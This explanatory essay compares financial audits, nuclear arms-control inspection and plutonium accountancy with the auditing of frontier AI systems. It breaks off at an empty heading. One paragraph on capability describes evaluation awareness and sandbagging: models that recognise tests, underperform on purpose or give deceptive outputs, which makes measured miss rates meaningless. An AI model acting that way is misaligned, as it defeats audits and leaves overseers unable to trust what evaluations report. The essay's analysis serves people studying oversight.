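# Trust through verification when AI systems exceed their auditors' ability to check them

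## What it means to trust something because it has been checked

Much of people's trust in large organisations and machines rests on inspection. An investor believes a company's accounts because an auditor has examined them. A government believes that a rival is keeping a weapons treaty because inspectors have visited the rival's sites. In each case, someone looked for violations and found none, which justifies trust only if they would probably have found a violation had there been one. This is harder to assume with the most capable AI systems, because they are very large, their inner workings are hard to interpret, and they outperform the people who test them at a growing number of tasks. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors faced similar difficulties decades earlier, with factories too big to measure exactly and ledgers too long to read.

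### Trust in character and confidence from inspection

Philosophers usually start from trust between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes it as reliance with an added element. The person who trusts accepts being vulnerable and counts on the other to be both competent and willing. Annette Baier, whose work shaped much of this literature, identified the added element as the possibility of betrayal. An alarm clock that fails can disappoint its owner but cannot betray them, as a friend can. On this understanding, a person who keeps watching and constraining a friend past some threshold no longer trusts that friend. Rival "risk-assessment views" set motives aside and define trusting people as judging the risk of relying on them to be low, for whatever reason.

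Inspection fits the risk-assessment view much better. A customs officer who opens a container learns a good deal about the container and very little about the shipper's character. Belief in a person's good character extends to situations nobody foresaw, whereas confidence from inspection covers only what the inspector examined, on the day of the visit. A large advantage of inspection is that it can work between enemies.

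Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the party making the claim does not fully control. A company that designs its own safety test, runs it and publishes the score has offered evidence, but a reader who accepts the score is still taking the company's word. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides verification in arms control into monitoring what the parties do, analysing the resulting data, and judging whether a party has complied, and notes that this judgement is often political as well as technical.

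An audit is a structured check by an independent party that ends in a stated opinion others can rely on. An international auditing handbook's *Glossary* (2009) defines an assurance engagement as work meant to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the thing examined. Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit justifies, and it depends on what the auditor could see and test. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), from the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards, permits two grades of assurance, "reasonable" and the weaker "limited". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four grades for companies that build the most capable AI models. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and relies heavily on the company's own statements. The highest would let an auditor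 rule out significant deliberate deception, but when the proposal appeared in January 2026, nobody yet had the technical means to reach it.

### O'Neill's worry

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that more checking produces more trust. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) argues that no safeguard is complete, and that behind every safeguard is somebody whom others must trust in turn. Checking therefore moves trust from the inspected party to the inspector but never removes the need for it. When auditors scrutinise accounts, for example, someone then has to ask whether the auditors are trustworthy.

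Her second argument is that checking changes how the people being checked do their work. Over two decades, British governments had extended auditing from finance to schools, hospitals, universities and the police. Inspectors needed numbers, so they favoured indicators that were easy to measure, and professionals responded to those indicators. Schools had reason to pick the exam board with the easier papers, even where the syllabus was worse, and hospitals had reason to favour whichever procedures shortened the waiting list fastest. Conscientious professionals spent their time on records instead of patients and pupils. The public still told pollsters that it mistrusted them, and the usual remedy was more accountability. O'Neill concluded that the fashionable methods of accountability damage trust and feed a "culture of suspicion".

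O'Neill's explanation of how accountability fails is stronger than her evidence that it has failed. She holds that polls are a poor guide to whom people trust, since people who say they mistrust the water companies still drink tap water. Yet her evidence that accountability has failed is that reported mistrust kept rising as audit spread. She is fair to test the reformers by their own standard, but the two trends coinciding does not show that one caused the other. Her account of perverse incentives does not depend on polls, and it applies to any check that measures a proxy for what people care about.

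O'Neill wanted checking to continue, but as what she called intelligent accountability: independent judgement by people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she gave audit a narrower job than "increasing trust". She argued that an audit is worth having if it reveals who is trustworthy and who is not, in a form that people without expertise can use. This is hard, she explained, because untrustworthy parties have to hide their untrustworthiness, since a false promise that anyone can see through fails at once.

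### What inspection needs in order to support trust

Inspection needs at least five things, any of which can fail on its own: a clear standard, access, a measurement that distinguishes compliance from violation, a competent and independent inspector, and a consequence for violations.

An auditor needs a standard to check against. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an AI company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that claim without anyone learning anything useful. The auditor's access determines how much of the inspected party the verdict covers. The sixteen principles of verification that the UN Disarmament Commission drew up in 1988, reproduced by UNIDIR, require a regime to cover all relevant weapons, facilities and activities, and ask the parties to promise not to conceal anything deliberately. Access to AI systems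 falls well short of this. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, meaning that they could send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can.

Even an inspector who sees everything may have no measurement that distinguishes forbidden work from permitted work. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, the arms control analyst Brad Roberts (2001) gives the example of biological weapons. Treaties permit defensive work and forbid offensive work, but the line between them is unclear, whereas a nuclear test has either happened or not. Roberts's essay is mainly about the consequences of violations. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, had complained that governments argued at length over how to detect cheating but hardly discussed what to do next. In *The Violation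 of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) held that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator also expects to lose more than the violation gains. A violator has nothing to lose by trying if the injured side merely restores the earlier military balance.

The best evidence on independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings,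 unannounced, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. The new rules cut such false passes by 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so lack of skill did not explain the false passes. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It does count against a sweeping version of O'Neill's worry, since closer checking improved conduct here. One likely reason is that the auditors measured pollution itself, so the plants had no easier indicator to target.

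### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that of 1,000 inspected parties, 100 are in violation and 900 are compliant. Suppose also that a compliant party passes inspection 95% of the time, and that false alarms or faulty instruments account for the rest. How much a clean report proves then depends on the miss rate, the probability that a check finds nothing when a violation is present.

| Miss rate | Violators who pass | Compliant parties who pass | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
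|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 855 | 5 in 860, about 0.6% |
| 80% | 80 | 855 | 80 in 935, about 8.6% |
| 95% | 95 | 855 | 95 in 950, exactly 10% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write *p* for the prior chance of a violation, *m* for the miss rate and *s* for the share of compliant parties who pass. Then the chance of a violation after a clean report is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

The value of a clean report depends on the inspector's ability to find violations. A clean report multiplies the odds of a violation by *m*/*s*, where *m* is the chance that the inspector misses a violation and *s* is the chance that the inspector clears a site without one. If *s* is 0.95, the factor for an inspector who misses 5% of violations is 0.05/0.95, or about one nineteenth. For an inspector who misses 95% of violations, the factor is exactly 1, so the clean report carries no information, however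 long the visit or thick the file.

Repeated inspections help less than one might hope. Ten clean reports from inspectors who each miss 80% of violations would bring the 10% down to about 2% if their misses are independent. If all ten inspectors miss the same violations, the other nine reports add nothing to the first.

In Gujarat, auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues repeated the measurements and found that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors named was guilty, they missed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. Of every 100 plants, 93 received a clean report on particulates, and at least 52 of those were in violation. A regulator who knew the true rate could therefore have lowered the estimated probability of a violation from 59% to 56% at best after seeing a clean report. The regulator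 had come to look at the audits only as a formality, which was sensible given these figures.

Duflo and colleagues could quantify the failure because a second team measured the same pollutants at the same plants, usually within a couple of weeks. Without a better measurement for comparison, any estimate of the miss rate is a guess.

### Three ways to exceed an auditor

A system can outgrow its auditor by volume, by opacity or by capability, and each does something different to the miss rate.

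The mildest case is volume, when an auditor could read any given page but doesn't have time to read them all. Financial auditors deal with this by sampling, and if they sample at random, they can at least calculate the chance of missing an error of a given size.

A system is opaque when the auditor has all of it but no known way to read it. Large AI models are the main example. Each is a mathematical function containing billions or more adjustable numbers, called weights. The model takes in text as a string of numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs come closer to example texts or earn higher scores on set tasks. Unlike a line of source code, which expresses an instruction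 that a programmer chose, or a ledger entry, which refers to a payment, a single weight refers to nothing on its own. It contributes slightly to a great many outputs, and any one ability depends on a great many weights. An auditor with white-box access, who can see the weights and the model's internal activity, may therefore have a perfect copy of the system and still not know what it will do next week. Researchers can recover parts of the structure, but nobody can yet read a large model from end to end.

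More capable systems can be harder to audit for two reasons. First, the auditor may be unable to judge the work, as a novice cannot grade a specialist's proof or a security engineer's code. Second, the system may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may perform below its true ability, which they call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues expect both problems to grow. They foresee several models working together on solutions that people struggle to follow even with the models' written reasoning, and they think deceptive outputs and strategic underperformance will become more likely as capability rises. The second problem undermines the arithmetic above the most, because a miss rate measured on systems that behave the same whether or not anyone is watching may not hold for a system that changes its behaviour when tested.

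An auditor can still sometimes check the work of a more capable system, because checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes a minute with a pencil. The difference is vastly greater for numbers hundreds of digits long. Computer-checked proofs rely on the same difference, since a small, simple program can confirm each step of a proof that no person could have found. In such cases, the auditor only needs to be able to follow the evidence that comes with the answer.

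Many audit questions are hard to answer because they ask whether something is absent, such as a secret plant in a state or a hidden tendency to deceive in a model. Finding one secret plant proves that the state has one, but an honest state has no single piece of evidence that would prove it has none. Brundage and colleagues describe a closely related problem, which they call the completeness problem. An AI company can show an auditor every system on a list, but the auditor still has to establish that the list leaves nothing out.

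## How nuclear arms control inspected what could be counted

Nuclear inspectors have faced the completeness problem since the 1960s. They visit the sites and items that a state has declared to them and confirm that the declaration is accurate, while the job of finding what the state has not declared falls mostly to satellites and intelligence services. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how both halves of this work performed over about fifty years.

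Inspection suits things that are few, large or radioactive. A missile that flies thousands of kilometres needs a base, a launcher and test flights. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that can sustain a nuclear explosion, are rare and radioactive. They are also the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, as Baker notes, so inspectors track these materials more closely than bomb design.

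### From declaration to search

Nuclear arms control starts with states declaring what they have. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised never to build any, and each must report how much nuclear material it holds and where. Under later treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side told the other where it kept its missiles, launchers and bombers.

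Governments can lie in these reports, but Baker points out that compulsory reporting forces a liar to give details. If Russia gave only a national total of its long-range missiles, an accuser would need to know most of its bases to refute the figure. A separate figure for each base is much riskier to falsify, because a visit to a single base can expose the lie. Liars also contradict themselves, as Syria did about its large purchases of barite, a heavy mineral. Syria said the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as filtering acid. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that inspectors later judged "very likely" to have been a secret reactor.

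Inspectors then go to the declared sites and compare what they find with the report. Much of this work is simple, such as measuring items with a tape, going through checklists and tipping cans of nuclear material to test their weight. Inspectors use radiation detectors, scales and laboratory samples to catch subtler cheating, such as dummy items or slightly underfilled cans. Serial numbers and other features that are hard to copy stop a state from swapping a declared item for a substitute. At nuclear plants, inspectors also compare the building with its floor plan, because a building's design can make cheating easy to hide.

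Inspectors of nuclear material cannot watch every storage site all year, so they leave seals and cameras behind. If the seal is intact and the camera recorded nobody near it, the last count still holds. Inspectors also come at short notice and pick containers at random, because a state that knew which ones they would open could divert material from the others without being caught.

All this can work perfectly at every declared site while a secret site operates elsewhere. To find secret sites, governments use satellites, radar, spies, defectors and records of trade in specialised equipment. The missile treaties made this easier by forbidding each side to jam the other's satellites or hide mobile missiles under nets. But a satellite image or stolen document seldom settles a dispute, because the image may be ambiguous and the document may be forged. Some agreements therefore let inspectors demand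 to visit almost any place in the country.

### Missiles

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to verify than a limit, because inspectors who find one banned missile can prove a violation without knowing how many others exist.

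According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the United States declared 31 sites and the Soviet Union 133, and inspectors checked the declarations during the INF Treaty's first 90 days. The destruction of missiles began in the same period. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading the American team that watched the destruction of the first Soviet missile, at the Kapustin Yar test range. The Soviet hosts opened both ends of the missile's canister, and the Americans measured the missile to confirm that it was an SS-20, the mobile missile that had most worried NATO. An official history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists records that 129 American teams went to observe such eliminations. By the end of May 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692.

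The number of inspections is less certain than the number of missiles. International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reports that the American envoy Stephen Steiner, speaking in Moscow in May 2001, put the total at 851, with 540 conducted by the United States and 311 by the other parties. The State Department's sheet, five days older, gives 851 for the United States and 540 for the other side, apparently because someone mistook the overall total for the American one. Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* gives a third pair of figures, 770 and 440. Steiner's numbers fit the rest of the evidence best. The head of the American inspection agency counted slightly more than 400 American inspections by May 1991, and the treaty's yearly quotas allowed only 125 more short-notice visits in the remaining ten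 years.

Each side also stationed up to 30 inspectors outside the gates of one of the other's former missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. They checked departing vehicles for banned missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they emitted.

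A clean inspection under the INF Treaty showed that the declared missiles were gone and that the declared sites no longer held any. It could not show that the original declaration had been complete, so each side relied on satellites and spies for that. The treaty also did not reduce the number of warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both sides could refit them for weapons that the treaty did not cover.

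The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) and its successor New START, signed in 2010, extended inspection to the long-range missiles and bombers that each country relied on for deterrence. The treaties limited these weapons instead of banning them. Under New START, each side could deploy 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, with 800 launchers in total, as *After New START* (2026) summarises. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two governments exchanged large amounts of data, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*.

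Counting warheads was harder than counting missiles, because one missile can carry several. START had assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads directly. The host opened the front end of a missile and laid a soft cover over the contents, so the inspectors could count the objects underneath without learning their design.

### Nuclear material

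The NPT leaves inspection to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement, the standard contract between the agency and a state without nuclear weapons, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and inspectors check those accounts. Baker puts the agency's worldwide verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million.

The IAEA has had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it must notice. Its threshold is the amount it thinks a state needs for one weapon, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a competent designer could build one with between an eighth and a half of that. Inspectors come every one, three or twelve months, depending on how soon a state could turn the material into a bomb. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95%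 chance of detecting a diversion.

Random selection lets inspectors meet such a target without checking every item. Suppose a store holds 1,000 sealed cans and the state has emptied ten of them. Inspectors who check 260 at random will miss all ten slightly less than 5% of the time. If the state instead takes a little from each of 100 cans, checking 30 at random is enough, but each measurement must be much more sensitive. IAEA inspectors therefore take quick, rough readings of many containers and precise readings of a few. The calculation assumes the material comes in cans. Plants that handle it as liquid or powder add measurement error, which grows with the size of the plant.

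No state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a declared site under these agreements. Deterrence probably explains part of this, since several governments wanted a bomb but pursued one outside declared sites.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards. In 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, inspectors learned that it had come close to building a nuclear weapon. Part of the secret programme had operated in buildings next to the declared ones that inspectors had been visiting.

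The agreement was designed to confirm that declared material stayed in peaceful use, and it gave inspectors very little power to look elsewhere, so they did not miss Iraq's secret work through carelessness. The miss rate, in the sense used earlier, was perhaps 5–10% for theft from a declared store and close to 100% for a secret plant. Iraq's clean reports were therefore good evidence that declared material had not been diverted, but almost worthless as evidence that the country had no secret program.

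Baker collects several explanations for why negotiators around 1970 left this gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought most states lacked the skill to build a complete fuel cycle themselves. Governments would not have accepted inspectors with the right to go anywhere, and the inspection agency had no good method for finding hidden plants. The judgement about skill became outdated, and the expectation about intelligence agencies proved wrong in Iraq's case. Correcting the agreements required each state's consent, so the gap stayed open until a near disaster made it politically possible to close.

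The IAEA corrected this with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that it began signing with states in the late 1990s. A state that accepts it must also report uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, research that uses no nuclear material, and other buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice. With some qualifications, they can also go to nearly any other location and wipe surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory then tests for particles of uranium or plutonium that the state has not explained.

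This gave the inspectors the right to follow up a suspicion, but the suspicions still come mainly from national intelligence agencies, which choose what to share. Baker found no sign that the IAEA has a comprehensive method of its own for finding hidden sites. The protocol is also optional, and the IAEA is slow to reach conclusions under it. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force for undeclared material or activities.

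### How good the record is

Baker groups nuclear agreements into three types and finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each type had no known major failure. The known major failures occurred under earlier, weaker systems.

| Type of agreement | Strongest system | Its known record | Weaker predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol | Found uranium traces at three undeclared Iranian sites | Safeguards alone missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
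| US–Soviet and US–Russian missile limits | Data exchange and inspections under INF, START and New START | One accusation of serious secret cheating, against Russia over the INF Treaty | Treaties checked by satellite alone produced several accusations, most of them ambiguous |
| Bans on nuclear tests | A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations | Detected all six North Korean tests | Could not settle whether a state secretly tested a weapon in 1979 |

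This is encouraging, but it rests on very few attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, a system that has caught six violations out of six could still have a miss rate of up to 39%, and one that has caught a single violation could have almost any miss rate. North Korea also announced its tests, so they are weak evidence of whether the sensors would detect a small, deliberately muffled explosion. Baker calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work.

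A perfectly hidden violation would not appear in any such table. Baker gives two reasons to think there are few such violations. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, both of which require others to know about the weapons. New governments also tend to disclose what their predecessors hid. These reasons apply much better to finished arsenals than to programmes that stopped halfway.

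### Detecting enough, in time to respond

American officials promised the Senate "effective" verification of arms treaties, not that they would catch every violation. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, gave the usual definition at the 1988 INF hearings. Under it, the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator any benefit.

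The standard depends on the size of the violation, the time it takes to detect and the time the victim needs to react. A dozen hidden warheads would hardly matter to a country with 1,550 of its own, but they would matter a great deal if both sides had agreed to keep twenty, so deeper cuts need better inspection. The IAEA uses the same reasoning in its thresholds. It treats one bomb's worth of material as significant and aims to detect its diversion within the time needed to build the bomb.

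Fred Iklé thought governments neglected one part of the definition, responding to violations. He warned in 1961 that a government that catches a violator may still be unable, politically or militarily, to do anything useful about it. The evidence may be disputable or come from a source the government cannot reveal, and allies may prefer not to pursue the matter.

Detecting a violation did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. Soon after it accepted safeguards, IAEA inspectors found on their first attempt that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. After years of diplomacy, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and it later tested a bomb. The NPT prescribes no penalty for breaking it. The IAEA can suspend technical help and report a state to the UN Security Council, whose members decide whether to act.

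The end of the INF Treaty is harder to fit into a favourable reading of the record. The treaty's ban was permanent, but its inspections stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having secretly developed and tested a banned missile, which Russia denied. After five years of complaints failed to persuade Russia to give up the missile, the United States left the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively counts this as a success for American monitoring, which relied chiefly on satellites and other remote sensors. The monitoring probably did succeed at detection, but by Nitze's definition it looks more like a failure, since Russia kept the benefit.

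### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that states seldom limit their weapons by agreement mainly because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see things that a rival could exploit. The inspected state has to be transparent enough to reassure its rival, but too much transparency shows the rival where to strike and how weak the defences are. In many cases no level of inspection satisfies both conditions, so the states keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal. One of the paper's cases is Iraq in the 1990s, whose government had reason to fear that inspections would help the United States attack it.

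The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection in the first missile agreements of the 1970s because it feared espionage, and those agreements covered what satellites could count. START allowed either side to suspend almost the whole inspection system in a crisis while it dispersed its forces, because a missile whose location the enemy knows may not survive a first strike.

It also shows that negotiators can reduce the conflict. The soft cover over the warheads let inspectors count them but hid their other details. Hosts escort inspectors and examine their equipment, and IAEA cameras do not send live pictures out of the plant. With such precautions, states have allowed inspectors near secret centrifuges and missiles.

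Coe and Vaynman's argument limits what we can conclude from Baker's results. Baker studied agreements that states had signed, and states sign where they can find a tolerable form of inspection. A good record among those agreements does not mean that verification would have worked for weapons that no treaty covers.

### Biological weapons, where nobody inspects

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Biological weapons are hard to inspect because a fermenter that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a small stock of bacteria can become a large one within days. Inspectors therefore have nothing comparable to missiles they can count or kilograms of material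 they can account for. Brad Roberts pointed out that the line between defensive and offensive work is also unclear, which makes inspection harder.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, was one of its three depositaries, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it operated behind Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them for years. The West learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

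Diplomats spent six years from 1995 drafting a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He argued that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance, because a cheater could easily hide illegal work inside legal work. He also argued that visits would expose American defence research and drug companies' trade secrets, and that the protocol could weaken export controls. The first two objections together match the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspection is too weak to catch cheaters but too intrusive for states that comply.

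Supporters of the protocol, including America's European allies, replied that it could be useful without catching every violation, because declarations and the risk of a visit would make cheating harder and give governments a lawful way to investigate suspicions. Inspectors had also been visiting commercial chemical plants since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules let the host shield sensitive equipment to protect secrets.

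The Soviet case partly supports both sides. British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991 under a special arrangement, and their hosts offered innocent explanations for what they saw. The hosts would probably have offered the same explanations during routine visits. But the experts already had Pasechnik's testimony and no standing right to act on it. Before the Additional Protocol, the IAEA similarly had no authority to inspect a site on the basis of a tip from an intelligence agency. The 2001 draft would have been more useful for following up tips than for finding violations unaided, and Mahley's objection is far stronger against the second use than the first.

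### After New START

The missile side of this system has largely ended. Both governments paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended both inspections and data exchange in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Some critics then called New START a "zombie" treaty because its limits were still in force but nobody was checking them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

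The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving long-range nuclear weapons without any treaty limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides informally keep to the limits for another year, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered. Donald Trump wanted a new and better treaty, and American officials wanted it to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage". Russia's foreign minister said on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did.

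The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable or plan for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. In December 2026 no negotiations were under way in any format.

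For now, each government has to count the other's weapons from outside. It can still count silos, submarines and bombers reasonably well by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile, which New START inspectors had counted by opening the missile's front end. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators in February that if Washington began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster.

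## Plutonium plants too large to measure exactly

Random checks work well on sealed cans of plutonium because inspectors can count the cans and weigh them one at a time. A reprocessing plant has no cans until the last stage. Its operator chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium. For most of the process, the plutonium is in liquid form in tanks and pipes behind thick radiation shielding.

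The IAEA learned to inspect plutonium plants at small facilities. Karlsruhe in Germany processed about 30 tonnes of fuel a year, and Tokai in Japan about 100. In the 1980s Japan decided to build a plant at Rokkasho that would process 800 tonnes a year. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) calls it the largest challenge the agency had faced. Instruments had improved since the early plants, but their error was still a percentage of the plutonium measured. At the same percentage, the error in kilograms would be eight times as large at Rokkasho as at Tokai.

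### Balancing the books in kilograms

Inspectors check these plants mainly by material accountancy, which is bookkeeping applied to plutonium. The operator draws a boundary around part of the plant, measures the stock inside it at the start and end of a period, and measures everything that crosses the boundary in between. The difference between what should be there and what is there is what the IAEA calls "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

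MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments (including waste) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 7,200 kg and sends out 7,150 kg. It should have 350 kg left. If the staff find 340 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg. A thief may have taken it, it may be stuck inside a pipe, or an instrument may have read slightly high. In a store of sealed items, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure means something is wrong. In a plant that handles liquids or powders, the IAEA expects a figure other than zero, and sometimes a negative one, which means the staff found more plutonium than the records predicted.

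Some of the plutonium is very hard to measure because it clings to equipment, and small amounts stay in the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel. Nobody measures the plutonium in the fuel accurately until the fuel has dissolved, so the figure for how much arrives at the plant comes from a calculation about the reactor. Ehinger and Johnson recount that inspectors at Karlsruhe discovered the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so undissolved specks of fuel went unmeasured and ended up in the waste.

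A state can exploit this uncertainty without falsifying any records. It removes some plutonium, measures the rest honestly and lets the loss appear in the MUF, hoping that inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" and warns that the chance of detecting it is low in plants with very large throughput.

### What a 1% error can hide

The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium, about one bomb's worth, a "significant quantity". Spent fuel is about 0.9% plutonium, so a plant that processes 800 tonnes a year handles about 7,200 kg of plutonium. A 1% measurement error on that is 72 kg, or nine significant quantities.

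The 72 kg is a standard deviation, the typical size of the error. A plant that had lost nothing would still report a MUF above 72 kg about one year in six, so inspectors have to set the alarm higher. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years, they must set it at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 118 kg. A real loss of 118 kg would then set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to be twice as large, or 3.29 standard deviations.

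| Plutonium removed over a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 72 kg | 9 | 26% |
| 118 kg | about 15 | 50% |
| 237 kg | about 30 | 95% |

A plant that has lost one significant quantity therefore passes about 94% of the time, compared with 95% for an honest plant, so a clean annual balance hardly changes the odds that a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing. To detect a loss of 8 kg as reliably as the 237 kg loss in the table's last row, the operator would have to measure the year's plutonium to within about 0.03%.

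Taking more measurements does not solve this. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors, but a badly calibrated tank adds the same error to every measurement.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this case against the IAEA in his 1990 paper *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* According to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Miller used the same 1% error and factor of 3.29, and put the threshold for Rokkasho at 246 kg. That implies a throughput of about 7,480 kg, slightly more than the figure used here. The plutonium content of fuel varies. Tokai's plutonium output was about 0.7% of the fuel it processed, and Karlsruhe's was about 1%. At those rates, the 1% error for a plant of Rokkasho's size would be between 55 and 80 kg.

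The 1% figure is less certain. It is an international standard from the 1970s for what a reprocessing plant can achieve in normal operation, and the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary still lists it. A modern plant may do better. Rokkasho separated 1,880 kg of plutonium during test operation in 2007, and the accounts reproduced by CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, show a MUF of less than 3 kg, where a 1% error would be about 19 kg. But those accounts start at the separation stage, after the chopping and dissolving that cause much of the measurement difficulty. A single small MUF can also be luck, and an operator who wanted one could adjust the figures for unchecked waste.

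Miller's main conclusion does not depend on the exact percentage, and specialists who worked on Rokkasho's safeguards accept it. Ehinger and Johnson write that it was "always recognized" that the measurements could not statistically detect the loss of one significant quantity. The IAEA once acknowledged this limit by setting each plant an "accountancy verification goal" based on the loss that instruments could realistically detect there, which it calculated with the formula Miller used. Lyman reports that the term had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991. He suspects that the agency was hiding an embarrassing number, though some people saw the change as a tightening of standards.

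Lyman also argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as airports do. This would help them detect large losses. If they accepted a false alarm in 20% of years, the chance of detecting a 72 kg loss would rise from 26% to about 56%. The chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would be 23%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

### Tokai and Sellafield

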